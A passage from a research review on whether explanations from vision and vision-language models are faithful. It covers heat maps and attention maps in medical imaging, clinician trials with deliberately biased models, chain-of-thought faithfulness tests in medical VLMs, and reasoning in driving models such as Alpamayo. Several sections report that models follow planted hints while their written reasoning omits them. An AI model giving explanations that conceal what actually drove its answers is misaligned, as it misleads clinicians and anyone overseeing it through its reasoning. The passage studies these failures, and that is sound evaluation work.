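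They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, which includes heat maps; concept activation, which measures how strongly a model responds to a named concept; and training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. None was effective when the user did not know the shortcut in advance, and the problem was worst for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can only colour an area, so a user who sees colour on a blurred background has no reason to suspect the blur.

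Feature attribution also suggested that models relied on a shortcut when they did not. These false alarms make up a larger share of warnings when shortcuts are rare. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 rely on a shortcut, and a reviewer using heat maps flags 60% of those and 30% of the others. That is 6 faulty models and 27 sound ones, so more than four in five warnings are wrong.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Like related work, it compares explanations from models with and without a planted shortcut. A difference between the two sets shows that the explanations contain a trace of the shortcut. However, a hospital normally has one model and no copy without the shortcut to compare it with, and a person looking at a single map may miss a trace that a statistical comparison can find.

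Some shortcuts in real X-ray collections are hard to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a "detective" can tell the COVID-19 X-rays in a dataset from the others, the property could serve as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but found neither in three collections put together by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast affect the entire image, so a heat map has no particular place to mark. Testing the data with detectives can still reveal these shortcuts, but it shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a given model uses it.

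### Attention maps in vision-language models

VLMs are another source of heat maps. Each layer of the language model contains many attention heads. As the model writes an answer, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the preceding tokens. The weights on the visual tokens, arranged in the shape of the image, form an attention map. The model has to calculate these weights anyway, so the map takes almost no extra computation.

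*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that a few visual tokens, called attention sinks, usually receive a large share of the attention weight whatever the question is. These tokens may lie in areas of the image that have nothing to do with the answer. When the researchers removed the sinks, the most-attended visual token was often on the object the question was about. An unadjusted attention map can therefore make it look as if a model missed the relevant object when it didn't.

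*AnswerMap* (2026) tested attention maps by deletion, using questions about everyday photographs that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. The researchers greyed out the eight brightest cells of an eight-by-eight grid and repeated the question. The table shows how often the answer changed on two benchmarks. TextVQA requires reading text in the picture, and GQA asks about objects and how they relate.

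| Deleted area | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest cells of the attention map | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Brightest cells of a gradient-based map | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Brightest cells of an occlusion map | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Brightest cells of the AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On GQA, deleting the cells the model attended to most changed fewer answers than deleting random cells, even though the researchers had picked the layer with the most useful attention maps. The result depends on the model. Another test measured whether a map was bright at the spot where the model itself pointed. Attention did worse than chance on this test in the 4-billion-parameter model (an AUC of 0.38) and better than chance in the 8-billion-parameter model (0.63).

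The method in the fourth row cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. It shows the model each strip alone, asks whether the strip contains the object, and records the probability of "yes". The value of a cell is the product of the probabilities for its row and column, so a row at 0.9 and a column at 0.8 give 0.72. This requires 16 questions and no access to the model's internals. On a chest X-ray, the map could mislead if there is a nodule high in one lung and another low in the other, because it also highlights the two empty places where their rows and columns cross.

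Deletion tests can also make a faithful map appear unfaithful. Suppose an X-ray shows fluid in both lungs and the model attends to both and uses both. If a tester hides one lung, the model can still reach the same answer from the other, so the map appears wrong. Song and colleagues' *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026), a paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP, found a pattern of this kind. *AnswerMap* summarises the paper as finding that the faithfulness of attention varies from one input to the next, and that often no attended region is necessary on its own. If so, one overall verdict on attention maps would be misleading, and users would need to know which kind of input they are viewing.

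A sharp attention map isn't a sign of a correct answer either. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated the attention was on 3,090 questions to three small open VLMs, and found a correlation of 0.001 with correctness. The models did need the areas they attended to, since hiding the 30% of the image that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), a closely related study of the same model families, trained a classifier on 11 properties of the attention maps to predict whether an answer was right. It scored 52% to 55%, close to guessing, although a more complex classifier in a separate test reached an AUC of 0.73.

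This may be because attention shows where a model takes information from, not how it interprets that information. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that VLMs often attend to the correct evidence and still answer wrongly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) includes cases where the attention map marks the right object but the text gives it the wrong attribute. In *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues found that in the middle and later layers, objects the model invents receive as much visual attention as objects that are in the image. A bright spot on an attention map is therefore poor evidence that a reported finding exists.

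Newer methods try to use only the attention heads that matter. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each word's score would fall if a head could no longer attend to the image, and builds the word's map from the heads with the highest estimates. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. Its maps did better than existing ones in most comparisons. But in a caption about a woman leading a horse, the map for the word "a" already highlighted the horse, before the model had written "horse". This complicates the reading of any word-by-word map, because a radiologist who clicked on a word in a generated report might see the evidence for the next word.

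### A biased model in front of clinicians

A flawed heat map could still be useful if clinicians noticed its flaws. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023, *JAMA*) is the largest direct test of whether they do. Its participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

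Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help, to set a baseline, and six more with a model's predictions. In three of those six cases the model was ordinary, and in the other three the researchers had deliberately biased it. One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps, which in the biased cases could reveal the bias by marking irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

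Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's harm was about four times as large as the ordinary model's benefit. Heat maps offset only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but the maps did not protect the clinicians from most of the harm.

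Most participants were generalists rather than radiologists, and about two thirds did not know that a model could be biased in this way. Training might improve the result. But the trial made the task easier than it would be in a hospital, because half the predictions came from a biased model and the bias was crude. A clinician who sees one faulty prediction in fifty has less reason to study the map.

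*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), published in *Radiology*, compared two kinds of explanation. The researchers gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays and advice from a simulated AI system. Local explanations marked the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the advice. Global explanations showed similar images from earlier cases.

When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was incorrect, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. Marking a region helped physicians accept correct advice but did not help them reject incorrect advice. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with a local explanation.

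If these rates held elsewhere, local explanations would still lead to more correct diagnoses overall as long as the system was right more than a quarter of the time, because accuracy is 7.5 points higher with them when the advice is correct and 2.5 points lower when it is wrong. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement, but patients for whom the system fails systematically would be no better protected.

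A correct prediction may supply most of the benefit even without a heat map. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map, about seven of 875 readings, was not statistically significant.

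Clinicians nevertheless tend to like heat maps. In a survey in the same review, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM explanations high ratings for trust and ease of understanding. These ratings are consistent with the results above, because trust in a map can rise without any gain in accuracy. The reviewers rated only eight studies, about 16% of those they assessed, as having a low risk of bias, and some of these were surveys that did not measure diagnoses.

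### Written explanations for radiologists

VLMs can also give clinicians reasons in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and entered the diagnosis as free text. One group had no help. The other three each saw advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

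Accuracy was highest in the group given step-by-step reasoning. It was 12.2 percentage points higher than with no help, 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points higher than with the list. The confidence interval for the comparison with the diagnosis alone is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only the diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. Radiologists who simply copied the model would therefore have scored 5 points higher with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this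 excluded the cases where help could make the most difference.

The figures for wrong advice give little support to the researchers' conclusion that written reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The reasoning therefore made wrong advice neither more persuasive nor easier to catch. The list of five had a far worse result, with 80% adopting its wrong first choice. Doctors are taught to weigh alternatives in a similar way, which may have given the list's order more authority than it deserved.

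These radiologists were specialists working on hard teaching cases, and they rejected wrong advice much more often than the physicians in Prinster's study. The two results are difficult to compare because the cases, the advice and the way participants gave their answers differed. Neither study established whether the explanations reflected how the advice was produced.

### Heat maps for developers with a specific suspicion

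Defenders of heat maps can accept most of these findings but reply that they concern the wrong users. Adebayo and colleagues showed that explanations don't help people who do not know what to look for, but developers often do know. They may suspect a specific flaw because a radiologist has looked through the errors, because a slice-discovery program has found a pattern in them, or because they know how a hospital collected its images. Knowing how the images were collected could have raised such a suspicion about the COVID-19 detectors.

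One heat map proves little, but a developer who suspects that a pneumonia detector relies on side markers can make maps for 500 X-rays and calculate how much of the heat falls on the marker. If the markers cover 1% of the image on average but receive 15% of the heat, the suspicion is worth testing. The developer can then paint over the marker in each X-ray and, for comparison, paint over a patch of the same size elsewhere outside the lungs. If the detector's scores drop only when the marker is covered, it was using the marker.

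In this procedure, the heat map is used to find a possible shortcut and the altered images to test whether the model relies on it, so a false alarm wastes some time but doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion. When the map doesn't highlight a marker, that is weaker evidence that the model ignores it, because gradients can miss a feature that matters. Some shortcuts, such as sharpness or contrast, also have no location in the image. To check for those, a developer should skip the map and change the sharpness or contrast directly.

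A clinician can't do any of this during a shift, because they have one heat map for one patient and no edited copy of the X-ray to compare. The software's maker also may not have said which shortcuts it has ruled out.

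## Written reasoning in medical vision-language models

The reasoning a medical VLM writes before its answer can be convincing without being faithful. A model may describe a dense mass in the right lung when its diagnosis came from a remark in the referral note. Researchers mainly test for this in two ways, both taken from work on text-only language models. In a planted-cue test, they add a hint to the input and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In an edited-reasoning test, they change the reasoning and check whether the answer also changes.

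### Where the two tests come from

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position. When given a new question, the models often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning, and they wrote detailed arguments for that option even when it was wrong.

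Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that reason at length by putting a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually chose that answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning instead. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose the share of the population that has at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the 24% figure, so the model had relied on its written calculation.

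The same model relied on its reasoning far less on other tasks. Reasoning changed its answer on more than 60% of algebra problems but less than 10% of school science questions. It got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so the steps it wrote were of little use. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. A medical model may therefore write reasons that make no difference to its answer, especially when the question is easy for it.

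### Planted cues in medical questions

Moll and colleagues (2025) applied the planted-cue test to chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. They added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box marking part of the image, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the cue. Four radiologists validated the automated grading. According to the summary by Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) in *Position, Not Provenance*, cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and accuracy was a poor guide to explanation quality.

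*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, though without images, and added a line stating that a particular option was correct. When this hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Without the hint, the models were right 86% to 92% of the time. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did.

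Following such a hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may know it. But a doctor who read ChatGPT's explanation would think the answer came from the patient's symptoms. The older trick of always putting the correct option in the same position had almost no effect on these models, which chose that position in only 1% to 2% of cases where it was wrong.

Afolabi and colleagues also blacked out one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. A model can often work out a missing step from the rest, so the other 90% of steps were not necessarily irrelevant. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

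*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used a finer measure on similar exam questions. It compared how much each piece of patient information affected the answer with how much the explanation implied it did. Clinical test results tended to have a large effect, but how well the explanations reflected this varied widely. GPT-3.5's explanations were moderately faithful by this measure, and those from the stronger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less so.

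In their written reasoning, models seem to mention cues in an image less often than cues in text. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked general VLMs which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They planted text cues, such as an asterisk beside one option, and visual cues, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned the cues more often than other models, which almost never did. Even the models trained this way mentioned visual cues less often than text cues. In radiology, a pen mark or a side marker on the film might be a similar visual cue.

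Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader can spot this warning sign without knowing what the cue was.

### Changing one clinical detail

Planted-cue tests intervene before the model has written anything. Bhowal and Mahanta's method, CoT-Mediate, edits what the model wrote. They applied it to two small open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using 1,000 questions for each from VQA-RAD, and drew their main conclusions from questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly "yes" or "no". An invented example shows how an edit works:

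1. The model receives an X-ray and the question "Is the mass in the left lung?" It writes that there is a dense mass in the left lower lobe and answers "yes".
2. GPT-4o-mini changes "left" to "right" and leaves the rest of the text alone. It also records the answer that a reader of the edited text would give, which is "no".
3. The model receives the same image and question together with the edited text, and answers again.
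4. If it now answers "no", the answer followed the edit. If it still answers "yes", the edited detail did not decide the answer.

The researchers gave the model each edited text in two ways. They either labelled it "Evidence" and told the model to base its answer only on that evidence, or put it where the model's own reasoning normally goes, so that the model only had to add the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the edit.

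| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, as own reasoning | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, as own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 33.3 | 73.5 | 55.9 | 61.6 |
| Presence or absence | 42.4 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Size | 17.5 | 72.5 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Left or right | 3.4 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |

Rewording the text without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the edited details must account for nearly all of the effect. The result also depends heavily on how the text is given to the model. LLaVA-Med appears to mostly ignore its reasoning when tested with labelled evidence, but to mostly rely on it when tested with the other method.

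Edits that changed the side of the body had the least effect in both models. Even when the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed only 5 of 29 such edits and MedGemma 18 of 38. A radiologist therefore can't assume that the answer is based on the side named in the reasoning, and confusing the two sides can lead to surgery on the wrong one. Bhowal and Mahanta suspect that the models represent left and right poorly. Some edits may also be harder to follow than others. Changing "a mass is present" to "no mass is present" almost states the new answer, but when the side is changed, the model has to compare it with the side in the question. No clinician checked the expected answers, which came from GPT-4o-mini.

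### Use of reasoning or deference to text

A model might follow an edit because it defers to any text it receives, in which case the test would not be evidence about its own reasoning. To test for this, Bhowal and Mahanta first removed the instruction to rely only on the evidence. The share of cases in which MedGemma changed its answer fell from 55.9% to 46.9%, so about a sixth of the effect came from obeying the instruction. LLaVA-Med's rate did not change significantly.

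They then kept the text identical and varied only the source named in front of it:

| Label on the same edited text | LLaVA-Med changed its answer | MedGemma changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma followed text attributed to the senior radiologist slightly more often than text attributed to the student. LLaVA-Med followed both about equally but was much less likely to follow text described as its own. It adopted the edited conclusion 16.0% of the time when the text was described that way, compared with 73.5% when the same text appeared where its reasoning would go. A general tendency to follow supplied text can't explain such a large difference, so the position of the text must matter.

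This is good evidence that the written text can determine the answer, but weaker evidence that the model reaches it by reasoning. LLaVA-Med's explanations averaged only 11 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the model writes that it looks enlarged, changing the word "enlarged" practically determines the answer.

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem with everyday photographs. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured pictures with misleading hints, and replaced its reasoning with text from a run without hints. The model got 60% right with the full reasoning from that run, 76% with only the final answer, and 2% with the reasoning but not the answer. Most of the apparent effect of the reasoning could therefore have come from the answer it contained.

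An edited-reasoning test also makes the model's description of the image conflict with the image itself. In ordinary use, the two normally point to the same answer, and either might be enough to produce it. The image did have some influence when they conflicted. MedGemma changed its answer to follow the labelled evidence in 55.9% of cases when the image was present and 68.3% when a grey square replaced it.

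Following the text is not always desirable, either. When the edited text served as evidence, MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. In *Med-StepBench* (2026), models asked to detect false statements about medical images similarly missed more of them when a rationale written by a clinician accompanied the statement, but rationales written by a language model had no consistent effect.

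### Why written reasoning can lower accuracy

Step-by-step reasoning often makes medical VLMs less accurate. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) think this is because a model that relies on its own description of an image can answer wrongly if the description contains a mistake. They tested seven models on five sets of medical image questions, asking either for a short answer or for reasoning followed by an answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

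| Model | Short answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2 | 58.2 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4 | 61.9 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4 | 57.0 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set, and raised it by less than 0.1 points in the other. But reasoning made Qwen3-VL more accurate on general benchmarks, which include science and mathematics questions with pictures. In Microsoft's stress tests, most models also did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step.

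According to Wu and colleagues, the model first describes the image in words and then reasons from that description. As the text grows, the model pays more attention to what it has written and less to the image. If it describes a faint shadow in the lung as normal tissue, its later reasoning builds on that mistake.

Two experiments support this account. Accuracy with reasoning fell much more sharply than accuracy with short answers when the researchers blurred the images, and it also fell further than short-answer accuracy when they removed the images or made them black. Short answers therefore score higher partly because the model can guess them from the question, even without an image. A model that reasons may use the image more but still do worse because it reads the image badly.

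The two proposed remedies need no retraining. One adds the coordinates of a box around the relevant region to the prompt, and the other adds a description of the image from an expert-level model. On SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, the two together raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 66.2% to 84.5% with reasoning and from 71.9% to 84.4% with short answers. Reasoning and short answers ended up effectively tied for Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Lingshu, with reasoning ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Hulu-Med's accuracy with reasoning rose from 63.2% to 77.9% but remained far below the 88.5% it reached with short answers.

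These gains would be expected if perception were the bottleneck, but a good description may also contain the answer, which would help even a model that could not reason. In a hospital, someone would also have to find the relevant region first. The response format may partly explain Hulu-Med's weaker performance, since a medical model trained mainly to give short answers could do worse simply because the prompt asks for a different kind of response.

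Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, instead retrain the model on flawed chains of reasoning followed by corrected ones, so that it learns to check its first attempt. They report that diagnostic consistency rose by 5.4 points and hallucinations fell by more than 10 points. The training rewards correct answers, the right format and steps that agree with one another, but a model could receive all three rewards even if its reasoning had no influence on its answer.

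### What an unmentioned cue proves

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a hint changes a model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it. In a paper first published in July 2025, Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's output without further checks. They say a faithful explanation must meet four conditions. Its steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical factor, and they must be sound. An explanation need not describe every internal calculation, but it must include a hint that reversed the answer, because that hint was plainly critical.

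Whether written reasoning is faithful also matters in medicine. Among 1,000 papers on written reasoning from 2024 and 2025, about 22% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful, as did 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%).

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that omits a hint may be merely incomplete, because a network does many things in parallel and any short text must leave some out. They tested language models on everyday reasoning questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. At least 80% of the explanations from three small models failed the planted-cue test, and they examined these failures in three ways.

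Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so some of the explanations that left out the hint had still affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated up to 128 explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% for one model with 16 explanations, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. They take the increase as a sign that the models had left the hint out for lack of room, but the chance of at least one mention rises with *k* whatever the reason for the omission. If a model mentions a hint in 10% of its explanations at random, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A doctor normally reads only one explanation, which would have a 90% chance of omitting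 the hint.

Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which divides a hint's effect into two parts. Let *p*(hint, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer, let *c* be the reasoning written without the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning written with it:

direct effect = *p*(hint, *c*) − *p*(no hint, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, *c*ₕ) − *p*(no hint, *c*)

Suppose the hinted answer initially has a probability of 10%. Adding only the hint raises it to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Adding only the reasoning written under the hint's influence instead raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In the three small models, the professor hint had a clear indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The written reasoning therefore helped determine the models' answers.

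However, this result does not make the explanation any more honest to a reader. The hint may have led the model to write a one-sided argument that then produced the answer. The written steps would be real causes of the answer, but the reader would still not know why the model argued for that side. In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept that planted-cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount of it is dangerous. The two groups agree more than their titles suggest, since both consider written reasoning useful and want researchers to combine it with other tests.

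In a hospital, the omission can matter even if every written step is real. Suppose a referral note mentions suspected pneumonia, and a model reports pneumonia and describes a shadow in the lung without mentioning the note. The radiologist may treat this as an independent opinion. If the model would not have reported pneumonia without the note, the radiologist would be counting the referring doctor's suspicion twice.

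### Mentioning a cue and still following it

Training or prompting models to mention cues would make such influences easier to notice, but would not necessarily improve the answers. Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons in 50 pictures that it had read correctly without hints. They then added marks suggesting a wrong colour to the pictures, and in a further run also added a sentence suggesting the same colour.

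| | Marks in the image | Marks and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 of 50 (88%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Chose it without mentioning any cue | 40 of 50 (80%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

Counting only the unmentioned cues would make the model look much safer, although it made more errors. The explanations were also selective. For 35 of the 49 wrong answers in the second run, the explanation mentioned the sentence but not the marks. On a matched set of 40 pictures, asking the model to list its evidence and any cues first reduced the number of unmentioned cues from six to zero, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong answer 39 times.

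Three of the four open models in the study showed this pattern on the polygons. The result shows that errors and mentions of a cue can rise together. It does not show that mentioning a cue causes errors, because the researchers chose their main comparison after seeing the data, and a sentence is both more persuasive and easier to mention than a mark.

Newer commercial models varied widely from task to task. With both kinds of cue present, GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer on 19 of 22 questions about art style or visual similarity and never mentioned a cue. It followed the cues on none of 48 recoloured photographs.

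A hospital can test whether referral notes sway its model without relying on the model's explanations. It can run the same X-rays with the original note, with no note, and with a note that suggests a different disease, then count how often the diagnosis changes. Some changes are appropriate, because a doctor's note is often legitimate evidence. Changes are worrying when the image clearly shows the answer and the model follows a note that contradicts it.

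## Alpamayo and other driving models that state their reasons

Several driving VLAs write a reason before they plan a path, such as that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing. This reason can help a passenger or a crash investigator understand the car's behavior only if the path depended on it. Researchers test this as they do for medical VLMs, by editing the text and seeing how the output changes. Because the output is a path, they can measure how far it moves instead of counting changed answers.

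### How the text reaches the path

Much of this research uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose design the company describes in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A VLM receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent movement. It writes a sentence that names a decision and its cause, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the path by refining random noise in ten steps:

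*a*(*t* + 0.1) = *a*(*t*) + 0.1 · *v*(*a*(*t*), *o*, *r*)

Here *a*(0) is pure noise, *a*(1) is the finished plan, *o* stands for the images and the car's movement, *r* is the written reason, and *v* is the correction the expert has learned to make. The plan consists of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. Software converts them into the car's positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

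The expert receives the VLM's internal values for both the images and the reason. It can use the reason, but the design doesn't require it to, and the images alone may be enough to plan the path.

The model learns to write reasons from labelled recordings of real drives. The labellers, who are either people or VLMs such as GPT-5, usually start from a moment about half a second before the car reacts to something. They list possible causes from the previous two seconds, which keeps later events out of the reason. Then they watch the next six seconds to see what the car did, and write a sentence linking this to the causes they listed. But the sentence is a labeller's account of why a recorded car moved as it did, so a model that learns to write such sentences doesn't necessarily learn to report what produced its own path.

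*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways that models connect text and path. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens, each of which stands for a short movement, so every action token can depend on all the text before it. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene and condenses the result into a single planning token. Its planner uses that token rather than the text.

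In their survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place ORION among the models that describe a scene before acting. They think the main risk of such models is rationalisation after the fact, because the text can look like reasoning even if a separate planner produced the action.

### Which Alpamayo models had reinforcement learning

The *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards good reasons, good paths and agreement between the two. It reports that this stage improved agreement by 37%. Later papers differ on whether the model called Alpamayo-R1 went through it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, say the model was trained with reinforcement learning, while Manalu and colleagues say it was not.

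The Alpamayo-R1 paper describes training with reinforcement learning, but the model NVIDIA released under that name in December 2025 had none, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* documentation. NVIDIA renamed the released model Alpamayo 1 a month later. The next version, Alpamayo 1.5, was trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, was too.

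The 37% figure may not apply to any of these releases. NVIDIA repeats it on the Alpamayo 1.5 page, next to a leftover note to update the number once a 10-billion-parameter model exists. Alpamayo 1.5 is that size, so the figure apparently comes from an earlier model.

Comparing Alpamayo 1 with 1.5 also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, although Manalu and colleagues write that the two differ only in this final stage of training. Alpamayo 1.5 has a newer VLM and learned from 3 million written reasons, while Alpamayo 1 learned from 700,000, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025) model card.

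### Editing the reason and measuring the path

Manalu and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST had each model write its reason for a scene, then changed the text and had the model plan the path again from the same images. They deleted the reason, replaced it with meaningless dots, or inserted a decision from another scene. They also had a language model rewrite the decision, for example by changing "left" to "right", or reversed it with a fixed template.

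A path can shift slightly after any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit *T* in scene *s* is

Δ(*s*) = *D*(*a*_T, *a*_self) − *D*(*a*_para, *a*_self)

The model plans the path *a*_self from its own reason, *a*_T from the edited reason, and *a*_para from the paraphrase. *D* is the average distance between two paths. If an edit moves the path by 1 metre and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 metres, the effect of the edit is the difference, 0.6 metres.

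For comparison, the researchers blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that distance. The first two rows use 799 scenes from DriveLM, and the others use 349 events from an NVIDIA dataset.

| Model | Deleted | Dots | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Reversed by template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
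| ORION | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

Missing or meaningless text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than text with a different meaning did. Changing ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. In contrast, Alpamayo 1.5's path moved whenever the decision changed, but deleting the reason had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The images probably lead Alpamayo 1.5 to much the same path on their own, so the text matters mainly when it conflicts with them.

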